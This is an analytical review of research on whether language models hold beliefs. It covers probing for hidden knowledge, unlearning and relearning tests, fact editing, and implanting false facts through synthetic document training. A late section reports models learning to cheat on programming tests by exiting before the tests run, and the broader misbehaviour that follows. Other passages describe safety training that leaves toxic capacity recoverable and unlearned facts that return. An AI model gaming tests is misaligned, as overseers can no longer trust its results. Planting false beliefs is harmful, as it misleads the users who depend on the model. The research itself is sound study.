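For every model and every type of question, the probe gave a higher *K* than the best external score. The difference averaged 40 percent, but it was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. Llama's gap was small largely because Llama did fairly well when asked to check an answer, so it could confirm some answers that it rarely generated.

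In 7.2 percent of questions, the model never produced the correct answer in any wording and gave it a probability below 1 percent, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. Sampling many answers and choosing the best therefore has limited benefit, because the correct answer may never be sampled. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the list, accuracy rose to 32.0 percent.

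Although the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, it gave that answer only a 0.465 probability of being correct, so a researcher who used the probe to judge the answers one at a time would have rejected all six.

### Does the probe add knowledge or only read it?

The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, so some of its information might come from them rather than from Gemma. It can't have learned the test answers that way, because Gekhman and colleagues kept the test questions out of the training set. For questions about marriages, they also excluded the same couple with the spouses swapped. Halving the training set barely changed the probe's performance. If the training set contained nothing about the Volvo B58, any information the probe has about that bus must come from Gemma.

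The probe could still have learned general signs of a good answer. The correct answers in its training set matched the wording of Wikidata, the database behind the questions, while the wrong ones were sampled from the model at a setting that makes its output more random. The correct answers that the researchers added to the test also came from Wikidata. A probe that gave database-style names higher scores might therefore do well without any information about the particular fact. One could check this by adding correct answers from other questions to the test, such as the maker of a different bus, and counting how often the probe ranks those first.

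The comparison is also slightly uneven. The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tried three, none of which was trained. A score trained on the same 2,000 questions to combine all three might close part of the gap.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether the result is true. When a strong association leads a model to a wrong answer, as may have happened with "BMW" here, its internal processing looks much like genuine recall. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by comparing answers to the same question and by training the probe on questions the model could answer. A probe that detected only whether the model knew the answer could not have distinguished right from wrong answers to the same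 question.

Even if the probe adds no information of its own, it reads the model's activations after the model has processed the candidate answer. The words "Volvo Buses" may evoke a fact that the question alone does not. The experiment therefore shows that models can recognise answers they don't recall.

### A missing cue

People often remember a name as soon as they hear its first letter. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that much of what language models get wrong is in a similar state. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that led up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, they failed to give a consistent correct answer for 26 to 34 percent of them. (A passage can also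 help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.)

Whether a model recalls a fact can depend on the direction of the question. A model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. In multiple-choice tests, these reversed questions were no harder than the others, so the models could recognise the link in both directions. Obscure and popular facts also differed more in recall than in storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3 percent of the stored obscure facts, compared with 84.6 percent of the stored popular ones.

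When models designed to reason wrote out some reasoning before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that they couldn't give directly, but at most a fifth of the facts that they hadn't stored. Since each fact was a single link that needed no deduction, Calderon and colleagues think the reasoning mostly helped the models retrieve facts they had already stored.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom et al., 2026) tested a much smaller cue, the first token of the correct answer. In 16 models, it corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. A random first token made the models worse.

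A cue might help a model simply by supplying information about the answer, just as anyone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris. To test this, Sok and colleagues paired questions that had the same type of answer, then tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They matched the two tokens for how likely the model was to begin with them, and used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's leading candidates. If the cue only supplied information, the model should be equally confident when continuing from either token. The four models they tested were more confident after the correct token in 60 to 67 percent of cases.

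Scores of 60 to 67 percent are well above the 50 percent expected by chance, but the models may have recognised a much smaller share of the answers. If a model always prefers the right start when it recognises it, and otherwise prefers each start half of the time, a score of 60 percent implies recognition in 20 percent of cases, and 67 percent implies recognition in about a third. Some of the corrected errors on these questions were probably informed guesses.

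### A gate on recall

A cue may fail to bring out a fact if something else in the network blocks recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found features in Gemma 2 that respond to whether the model recognises a name. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found one feature that was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. Both features responded this way in all four categories.

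When the model recalls a fact about a person, attention heads copy information about the name to the position where the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, those heads paid less attention to the name, even if the model knew the person. In one example, this made the chat version of the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the "known" feature had the opposite effect, and the model invented a birth date for a made-up player. Random directions had much less effect on how often the model refused.

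These interventions were about twice the size of the whole residual stream, so they show what the features can do but not how the model normally uses them. Removing the "unknown" direction from the weights gives better evidence. This made the model refuse questions about unknown names much less often, so it evidently uses this feature when it declines to answer.

It is less clear how often the gate blocks facts that the model has, because the experiments on known names forced it shut. A misspelling might be a natural case, since the "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan". The link between Jordan and basketball is still in the weights, but the feature may prevent the model from using it. An experimenter could test this by weakening the feature on misspelled names and checking whether the model then answers correctly.

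### Attention heads that switch off

A whole component can be idle on one kind of text, as with the head in Llama 2 that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia. Guo and colleagues worked out how this happens in a one-layer model that learned to predict sequences of characters. Normally, the next character followed the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare's English. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character repeated the character before that one, so "h" and then "t" were followed by another "h".

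The MLP learned the letter pairs, and the attention head learned to copy. On most characters, copying would have made the prediction worse, so the head attended to the first token instead. Training reinforced this pattern. As the head attended more to the first token, training shrank that token's contribution, so attending to it did less harm to the prediction.

The rule for copying stays in the head's weights, but only three characters activate it. If a head that carries facts worked the same way, those facts could affect the output on one kind of text but not on another. Guo and colleagues measured prediction errors on whole samples of text, so they did not show that this happens.

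### Training that leaves the old behaviour in place

Developers often fine-tune a trained model to stop it from doing something. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what this does to the weights of GPT-2 medium, which readily produces insults and obscenities. They trained it on pairs of continuations, one polite and one toxic, to make the polite one more likely. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

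As in Beckmann's sum, an MLP adds stored vectors to the residual stream, each in an amount that depends on how well the stream matches that vector's "key". Some of these vectors promote swear words. Training barely changed them, but small changes throughout the earlier layers shifted the stream so that it matched their keys less well. When Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of these keys by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before training.

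Lee and colleagues concluded that training had bypassed the toxic vectors rather than removing them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later found that this was only a small part of the explanation. In several models, lowering the activity of the toxic neurons to its post-training level, and changing nothing else, produced only 2.5 to 24 percent of the reduction in toxicity that training did. The two results are compatible, because multiplying a key by ten can strongly activate a vector whether or not training had suppressed it. The ability to produce toxic text survived training, but most of the change in behaviour came from something other than the reduced activity of these neurons.

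*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a cleaner example in a small artificial network whose output units stay at zero until their input passes a threshold. After training suppressed one feature, the network still computed a useful score for it, but the score stayed below the threshold. Restoring a single number, the unit's bias, from a copy of the network saved before the suppression partly revealed the score. The same repair could fail when training could also change the network's internal representation. The paper doesn't claim that language models forget in the same way.

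### Erased or dormant?

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular information from a model, such as instructions for making a weapon. If the model then fails to answer questions about it, the information may be gone, or the model may still have it but not express it.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a strict definition of removal. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning really removes that date from a model, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from what they would have been if the organization had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead. Nobody can run this test on a real model, since it would require training the model again in a world with a different history.

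Researchers can instead measure how quickly the information comes back. Psychologists have long tested human memory in this way, by comparing how long it takes to relearn a list with how long it took to learn it. For a network, the natural measure is:

savings = 1 − (training steps to relearn the fact ÷ steps for a similar model that never had it)

If the unlearned model needs 20 steps and the other model needs 200, the savings are 0.9, and the unlearned model probably still had most of the information. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) applies a related idea to image-generation models. It treats rapid recovery of a supposedly erased concept as a sign that the concept was only dormant.

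The control is essential because a capable model may learn even a new fact in 20 steps. But a matching model that never had the information is rarely available, and Deeb and Roger see the lack of a reliable baseline as the main weakness of relearning tests. Some unlearning methods are also designed to slow retraining, which would reduce the measured savings even if all the information remained.

### Did the retraining do the teaching?

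Deeb and Roger made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They then retrained it on 628 of those facts and tested it on another 157, because a model can learn an answer from retraining even if it had not kept the knowledge. Learning the date of one event should not help the model guess the date of an unrelated one. But if unlearning had suppressed all the facts in the same way, undoing the suppression for some of them might also undo it for the rest.

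For information from the model's original training, the retrained models recovered at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy on the test facts. The original model went through the same retraining before the comparison, so practice with the question format can't account for the result. Another control is needed to check whether the same retraining helps a model that never learned either set of facts, and Deeb and Roger ran it with random names and birth years.

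The figure of 88 percent slightly overstates how much survived, because the tests were multiple choice. If each question has four options and the original model scores 80 percent, a recovery of 88 percent means a score of about 70 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the retrained model has regained 45 of the 55 points above chance, or about 82 percent, which is still most of the information.

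A low recovery rate is harder to interpret, because the facts may be gone or the retraining may have been the wrong kind to recover them. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods tended either to leave information that could be recovered by changing the emphasis in the prompt, or to damage the model's other abilities. A badly damaged model might fail the test even if it still held the facts.

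A simpler way to judge a small intervention is to compare how much information goes in with how much comes out. Multiplying seven keys by ten can't teach a network a vocabulary of insults, so the vocabulary must have been there already. But one small change is enough to teach a network the answer to a single yes-or-no question. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a case where the input was clearly too small to contain the output. Given the standard wording of an answer without the author's name, a model that had unlearned a set of authors filled in the right name about 90 percent of the time.

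In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training, and tested it on arithmetic problems. They compared a copy from the end of general training with one from slightly later, after some more focused training. Both learned from the same stored answers and the same random rewards. When the later copy had written those answers, the earlier copy improved by 2.9 percentage points on average and the later copy by 13.7. The rewards can't have taught them arithmetic, so the difference must come from what was already in the models.

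The best of the later copy's runs, on a different set of answers, went from 13.5 to 80 percent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because picking the best of 16 runs by its score uses the correct answers after all. The method also suits arithmetic better than facts, since the answer to a sum follows from the question. (Mao and colleagues call a model "dormant" when even correct rewards don't help it, which is nearly the opposite of how the word is used here.)

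*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) retrained models on factual questions by rewarding the correct answers they occasionally produced, and argues that this made stored facts easier to recall without adding new ones. But rewarding correct answers can teach new facts. If a model guesses a birth year at random and happens to be right, the reward can teach it the year. Testing on held-out facts is therefore as important here as it is after unlearning.

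### Which of these would count as standing beliefs?

None of the four accounts of belief would apply to the copying head or the toxic vectors, because the head is a skill, the vectors are a tendency, and neither represents anything as true. It is harder to tell whether the accounts apply to the stored facts.

A fact behind a closed gate is the easiest to classify. Suppose a model answers questions about Michael Jordan but not about "Michael Joordan". On all four accounts, the model can count as having a standing belief that Jordan played basketball, since it stores the information and uses it in ordinary conditions. The misspelling is an obstacle, much as sleep is for Corina the runner.

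If a model states a fact only after a hint or some written reasoning, a representationalist can say that the model believes the fact but has trouble retrieving it. A dispositionalist would call this an in-between case, because a typical believer would answer the question without such help. An interpretationist would ask whether attributing the belief to the model predicts its answers across different kinds of question better than attributing ignorance does. A functionalist would ask whether the model can draw conclusions from the fact without a hint.

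The case that Gemma knows who makes the Volvo B58 is weaker. Its behaviour suggests that it believes BMW makes the B58, or that it has no settled view, since it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally when asked to check them. Dispositionalists would judge by this behaviour alone, as would an interpreter of Davidson's kind. Lewis's interpreter could also consider the probe, and a functionalist would find that the information has very little effect. Even a representationalist would need evidence that Gemma stores the link between the bus and its maker, because the probe could rank the answers well for other reasons.

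The accounts differ most over a fact that unlearning has hidden. A representationalist could say that the model still believes it, as long as the representation is intact and would work normally once it was no longer suppressed. Most of the other accounts would imply that it doesn't, unless the fact still influences what the model does on other questions. Their defenders can argue that being ready to acquire a belief isn't the same as having one. A person who would believe it was raining if they looked out of the window doesn't believe it yet. The representationalist's best reply is that this person needs to see the rain, whereas Llama recovered the unlearned dates after retraining that contained no information about them.

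## Can interventions tell a belief from a disposition to say the same words?

Interventions can show that a single internal state causes many of a model's answers, which rules out the model having learned each answer separately. They don't show on their own that the state is a belief, because a well-organised habit of speech could also have a single cause. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to look at what the model does with the information besides stating it.

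### A hundred habits or twenty states

The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with only ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald. In 1981 Evans used this language to ask what a speaker has to know to understand it.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, compares two theories of that knowledge. One lists the 100 meanings. The other has 21 axioms: one for each name, one for each predicate, and a rule for combining them. The two theories give the same meaning for each sentence, so any fluent speaker fits both. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, connects this to a challenge from the philosopher W. V. Quine. The challenge is to explain what makes it true that one set of rules guides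 a speaker rather than the others, when several sets describe the speaker's behaviour equally well and the speaker can't state any of them.

Evans answered that the theories make different claims about causes. The list implies that the speaker has 100 separate states, one for each sentence, while the shorter theory implies 20, one for each word. Two of the 20 states help produce the response to any given sentence, and each state helps with ten sentences. The two kinds of speaker should therefore learn and forget differently. A speaker with 20 states who has met "a" and "F" in other sentences will understand "Fa" on first hearing it. If an injury destroys the state for "a", that speaker loses the ten sentences containing "a" and keeps the other ninety. A speaker with 100 states has to learn every sentence separately and can lose any one without losing the others.

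Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account, added a test based on revision. If a speaker with 20 states discovers that "a" names Harry, not John, one change corrects all ten sentences containing "a". *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) explains why Davies wanted more than evidence about loss. A speaker might store all 100 meanings separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two kinds of nutrient. If the nutrient supply fails along one row, the speaker loses every sentence about John at once, as if a single state for "a" had gone, even though the memory contains no such state and the ten cells only share a supply.

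The same thing could happen in a neural network. An ablation might remove all of a model's answers about the Eiffel Tower because they depend on a component that carries no information about where the tower is. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" is a better test. If all the answers change to ones that would be correct for a tower in Rome, the altered state must carry information about the city.

The 2020 essay raises the possibility that something like the nutrients could imitate revision as well. For example, a clerk with 100 index cards could hear that one name has changed and rewrite ten of the cards. The ten cards would change together even though they don't depend on a single shared card. Patching an activation during a run largely avoids this problem because the weights stay fixed, but retraining the model doesn't.

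### Davies's doubt about networks

Davies used the term "tacit knowledge" for what such a speaker has, which is more than behaving as if one followed a rule but less than having the rule written down somewhere inside. Budding sets out three conditions for it. First, the system's inputs and outputs must mean something. Second, a single mechanism, which Davies called a causal common factor, must handle all the inputs that belong together in meaning. Third, those inputs must share some physical property that leads them to that mechanism.

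In 1990, Davies argued that networks with distributed representations fail the last condition. Such a network represents "coffee" by a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If no pattern is shared by all sentences about coffee, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism will process them all.

Budding replies that the condition is too strict. In a language model, words with similar meanings start out with similar vectors, so the model can send related inputs to the same mechanism even if they share no exact pattern. This seems right in principle, since a mechanism can respond to a range of similar patterns, as the associative memory did when its keys overlapped.

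In most current models, however, "coffee" starts out with the same vector in every sentence, which would satisfy even Davies's original condition. The difficulty comes later, when the attention heads add context. To meet the condition, the model must reach the same later state from "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower built for the 1889 World's Fair". Similar starting vectors can't guarantee this, and two inputs can also be close together when they need different answers, as "is in Paris" and "is not in Paris" do. Whether a model meets the condition for a particular fact is therefore an empirical question, and Budding turns to experiments that intervene on models to answer it.

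### Why Evans didn't call it belief

A rat that has been sick after eating a certain food will avoid it. Evans thought it was loose talk to say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. As Wright explains, a person who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep it away from their family, give it to an enemy or take tiny doses to build up resistance. What they do depends on what they want and what else they believe. The rat can only avoid the food, so calling this a belief adds nothing to saying that the rat is disposed to avoid it.

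Evans thought tacit knowledge of a language was like the rat's disposition. Someone's tacit knowledge of what "a" means helps them speak and understand others, but Evans writes that it is "not even potentially at the service of any other project". It also doesn't combine with the person's beliefs to produce new ones. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, which quotes Evans, concludes that tacit knowledge of a language isn't knowledge of any kind.

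A language model might use its information about the Eiffel Tower much more widely than this, to plan a trip, estimate a distance, correct a user or, if told to, mislead one. The objection is therefore weaker for facts than for rules of grammar. But researchers have to demonstrate this wider use, because a model that could only recite facts about the tower would be in the same position as the rat, even if all its recitations had one cause.

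Wright also criticises Evans's description of the 20 states. Evans defined the state for "a" as a disposition to judge, on hearing "a" with a predicate the speaker understands, that the sentence is true if and only if John fits the predicate. But the definition for each name mentions understanding the predicates, and the definition for each predicate mentions understanding the names, so neither can be fully explained first. The 21st axiom, the rule for combining words, also has no state of its own, although the theory would be useless without it. And if the aim is only to describe causes, one could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that one brain state is involved in all ten sentences containing "a", which would describe the shared cause without saying that the state is about John.

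The last point matters for networks, because finding a shared cause doesn't show what it represents. Alexander Miller replied that a theory counts as a theory of meaning as long as it has to deliver the right meanings, whatever its axioms appear to be about. A more practical reply for networks is that if replacing a state with its counterpart from another sentence changes ten answers just as a change of city should, "this state represents the city" is a natural explanation, whereas "some state is involved in all ten" doesn't predict the new answers.

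Wright suggests treating a theory of meaning like a program that would explain how pigeons find their way home. The program describes how a pigeon could process information, without requiring that pigeons believe its individual steps or that the steps match brain states one to one. Researchers do something similar when they test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, so a positive result can fall well short of showing belief.

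Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, imagines someone who carries a spare heart and experiments on it to predict how other people's hearts will respond to events such as climbing three flights of stairs. Changing one feature of the spare heart changes a group of predictions and leaves the rest the same. By Evans and Davies's standard, this person has a tacit theory of hearts. Heal used the example to argue that the standard can't settle whether people understand each other by using a theory or by simulation. The example also shows that a person's predictions can share a cause without the person having anything we'd ordinarily call a belief in the theory.

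### A test for a shared cause

Suppose an experimenter changes one internal state so that a model now completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". What happens elsewhere depends on what the state was doing:

| What the model has to do | If it learned each sentence separately | If it has an organised habit of speech | If it has a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the same question in different words | Still says Paris | Says Rome | Says Rome |
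| Say which language is on signs near the tower | Still says French | Says Italian | Says Italian |
| Say where the Louvre is | Says Paris | Says Paris | Says Paris |
| Book a trip to see the tower | Still books Paris | May still book Paris | Books Rome |
| Mislead a tourist about where the tower is | No change | Says Rome, as usual | Names somewhere other than Rome |

The first two rows distinguish a lookup table from the other possibilities, and the Louvre is a control for whether the change just made the model say "Rome" more often. Only the last two rows help distinguish a belief from a habit of speech. The row about the tourist applies Evans's point about the poison, since a belief should lead to different behaviour when the goal changes.

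A mixed result wouldn't prove that the model has no belief, because people also miss obvious conclusions. David Lewis, for example, once believed that a street ran roughly east-west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Failure to update an implied fact is stronger evidence against belief if the model normally makes that inference without trouble.

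### Editing one fact

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where a language model stores a fact and to change the fact there. Budding treats their work as the main evidence that language models have causal common factors.

Meng and colleagues looked for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using causal tracing, a form of patching that restores a corrupted run's activations one at a time to see which bring back the answer "Paris". They found that MLPs in the middle layers were important, and suggested that such an MLP works as an associative memory, with the representation of "Eiffel Tower" as the key and information about the tower as the value.

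They then edited the memory directly. In simplified form, the change is:

change in weights = (new value − old value) × key

The result is scaled so that the key retrieves exactly the new value. This is called rank-one editing because the change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. The edit changes only one of the MLP's weight matrices and, as in the four-weight memory, hardly affects inputs with very different keys.

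After an edit, the model usually also gave the new answer to paraphrases of the original prompt, and its answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. In Budding's illustration, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin says that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary, since neither measure was perfect and the experiments used an early model.

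The paraphrases are a fairly easy test, though, because they all name the Eiffel Tower and the edit responds to the activations that name produces. A harder test would describe the tower without naming it, or ask which famous landmarks are in Paris.

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments and found that edits worked about as well in places that causal tracing had not picked out. This fits Makelov and colleagues' evidence that editing weights can override a fact that those weights never held. A successful edit still shows that many prompts about the tower pass through the edited layer. Budding adds that a fact may be spread over several layers, in which case tracing would find only part of the common cause.

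Also in 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing one fact in a model also changed its answers about other facts that followed from the edit. They called these further changes ripple effects, and many edits failed to produce them. For instance, a model might say that the tower is in Rome but still say that it is in France. Such an edit changes more than one sentence, because the paraphrases change too, but it changes much less than a change of belief ordinarily would.

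However, it isn't always clear what should follow from an edit. A one-sentence edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't specify whether the tower was moved there or built there. A person who heard only that sentence wouldn't know either.

### Implanting a fact with 40,000 documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by writing several paragraphs for each false fact, describing a world in which it was true. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F.

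They compared three ways of implanting a fact:

- **Prompting.** They had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions that the model reads before a conversation, and used the one that worked best.
- **Mechanistic editing.** They broke the description into single sentences and edited each one into the weights, using a more recent relative of rank-one editing.
- **Synthetic document finetuning.** They generated 40,000 documents that took the fact for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained the model on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents came to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 per fact.

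They then measured what they call belief depth in three ways. To test **generality**, they gave the model tasks where the fact was relevant but not mentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven, recommending safety rules for a commercial kitchen or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To test **robustness**, they told the model that someone had trained it on something false, asked it to criticise a passage containing the fact, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns. To test **internal representation**, they used probes to check whether the model's activations for the false fact resembled those for true statements.

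Mechanistic editing did badly on nearly everything, and often installed one consequence of a fact without the others. Prompting and document training both led models to use most facts in indirect tasks. One implanted fact was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked how to redesign a finance degree, the trained model recommended courses in psychology and neuroscience and cited the invented research.

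Prompting and document training produced different results when the models were challenged. One implanted false claim was that Kansas voters had approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, which they had rejected. When told to answer according to what it actually believed, the prompted model answered that the amendment had failed, while the document-trained model still answered that it had passed, by 52 to 48 percent. Letting a trained model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect, and models changed position during their reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases.

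Several control experiments bear on the difference between belief and a disposition to say certain words. In one, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but made them all paraphrases of the same description. The resulting models did about as well on direct questions about cakes as models trained on varied documents, but they used the fact much less in indirect tasks. Training on varied documents evidently leads a model to use the information more widely, which is one thing that should separate a belief from a learned answer.

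In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which it was told that the facts were false and that it had to pretend they were true. Without that instruction, the model no longer asserted them, so repeatedly producing false sentences in training was not enough to implant the facts. By contrast, labelling the documents as false without asking the model to pretend weakened only the most implausible facts.

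They also varied the model's goals by placing a document-trained model, and one that was only pretending to believe the same fact, in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. For plausible facts, the pretending model was much more likely to go back to the truth. This test provides evidence that is missing in the case of Evans's rat, because it examines the same words under different motives. If a model states a fact only because someone told it to, a strong enough reason against doing so should change what it says. The document-trained model apparently had no such conflict, since it treated the false answer as the safe one.

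### Where implanted facts fail

The results depended strongly on how plausible a fact was to begin with. Slocum and colleagues also used a stricter probe in a smaller model. They trained it specifically to pick out implanted falsehoods, rather than to learn truth from ordinary statements, and tested it on a fact it had never seen.

| Kind of fact | Example | Behaviour after document training | Could the stricter probe detect it? |
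|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | Held up well | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Held up well | Not for 3 facts out of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny | Yes |

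The model that had learned the false gravity law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Both tasks are verbal, and the model could respond differently in each even if its physics answers all had the same cause, because it may also have kept the true law and used it for criticism.

A probe can detect a statement without showing that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the stricter probe partly relied on features for how normal a statement seems. It also used features for hypothetical situations, which is a stronger hint of disbelief, since one can reason from a hypothesis without believing it.

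Trained models also responded to good evidence against an implanted fact, often abandoning it when they appeared to find the true account through a web search. A similar search persuaded the original model of the false account about as easily. Beliefs ought to respond to evidence, and implanted facts don't seem unusual in this respect.

Ordinary beliefs vary in robustness too. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how well a model's support for a statement survives alongside the other things it accepts or hasn't ruled out. A model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo less secure. For a statement *P*:

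stability of *P* = share of those other statements *x* for which *P*, given *x*, stays above the model's threshold for belief

Using probes on 12 models, Dies and colleagues found that median stability was higher for the locations of cities (0.88) than for medical facts (0.71). Among beliefs that a model held with similar confidence, the less stable ones shifted more when a user repeatedly challenged them, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. These results are correlations, so they don't show that the model's other beliefs kept the stable ones from shifting. But they suggest that an implanted fact should be compared with genuine beliefs of similar stability, because a genuine belief about an obscure drug may change sooner than an implanted one about cakes.

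Document training also tended to make models mention the implanted subject where it didn't belong when the training data left out the ordinary web pages and the special tag at the start of each document. For example, a model trained on false claims about an ALS drug brought up the drug when asked about careers in health policy. This resembles a habit of speech more than a belief, since believing something doesn't normally make a person keep mentioning it. Including the web pages and the tag removed most of this tendency without removing the implanted fact, so the tendency can't fully explain the results.

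The breadth of the model's new behaviour doesn't show that one state produces all of it, because training on 40,000 varied documents can change many responses separately. Slocum and colleagues found that a very restricted form of training, which allows each weight matrix only a rank-one change, could implant facts if it continued for ten passes through the documents. This suggests that the change can be simple, but not that it lies in one place. A direct test would be to patch the original model's activations for "cake" into the trained model at a single layer and check whether the oven code, the recipes and the maintenance budgets all return to 350°F.

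### One prompt, many answers

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, built a model that comes closer to having a single switch. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. After training, they put facts in the tag that the model had never been trained on. They wanted the model to treat whatever was in the tag as its own knowledge.

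A response counted as showing belief if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the rate of such responses rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. A single line in the prompt could change how the trained model debugged code and how it answered a question about causal reasoning. Since the model hadn't been trained on these new facts, the clerk's explanation doesn't apply, and the change must come from the tag.

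However, the rise from 0.09 to 0.86 partly reflects a change in what the model says about its sources. When the original model went along with a fact in the tag, it nearly always said where the fact came from, and so failed the test. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the source. They acknowledge that training a model on the measure of belief makes the measure less trustworthy. A model can learn to stop saying "the provided facts state" without any change in what it believes.

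For this reason they also examined the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they would tend to produce. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when the original model processed a false fact, but hardly appeared in the trained model. However, the signal also weakened somewhat for false statements outside the tag, so part of the effect may be a general loss of scepticism. The lens only reads activations, so it can't show whether the original model used the signal.

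The implanted facts also held up less well than those from ordinary document training when a user pushed back. The new method did better on another test, in which Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things, including Hogwarts and an invented river, were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single fact became much worse at this, whereas the model with the tag kept most of its ability. Some of the apparent depth of implanted facts may therefore come from damage to a model's ability to tell what is real. This may apply less to Slocum and colleagues' models, whose training also included ordinary web pages.

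### Does an implanted belief affect later learning?

A belief also affects what a person learns from experience. Jose and Stastny (2026) used this as a test in *Shallow Beliefs*. Models sometimes learn to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making a program exit before the tests run. Earlier research found that learning to cheat can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, as if it had concluded that it was a bad character. Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case largely prevents the bad behavior in other situations.

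Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by implanting the belief beforehand. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then passed behavioural tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, in which it spoke well of cheating, applied this view to related questions, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after further training on programming problems that it could solve only by cheating, it misbehaved more than models that had learned to cheat without the documents or any reassurance. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for those models. Reassurance in the prompt still protected against this misconduct.

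In another case, the researchers found that documents did influence later learning. When the documents linked cheating to particular ethical views that the models hadn't previously associated with it, models that learned to cheat took on those views. Jose and Stastny suggest that document training can add a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad.

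This is a serious problem for the idea that passing the depth tests is enough, because the model gave and defended all the right answers, yet the implanted view did not have the effect it should have had in training. It doesn't prove that the model lacked the belief, since the view was about what is acceptable rather than a plain fact, and a person can sincerely believe that something is harmless but still feel guilty after doing it. The experiment would be more informative with a comparison model that had acquired the same view in its original training.

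### Beyond speech

An actor who has prepared a role can answer almost any question in character. If the director changes the character's home town from Paris to Rome, the actor's answers about the character's childhood, accent and favourite food may all change together, and a single piece of information may well cause all these changes. But after the performance, the actor still goes back to their own home. A shared cause therefore doesn't distinguish believing something from playing a part, because the two differ in what the information controls.

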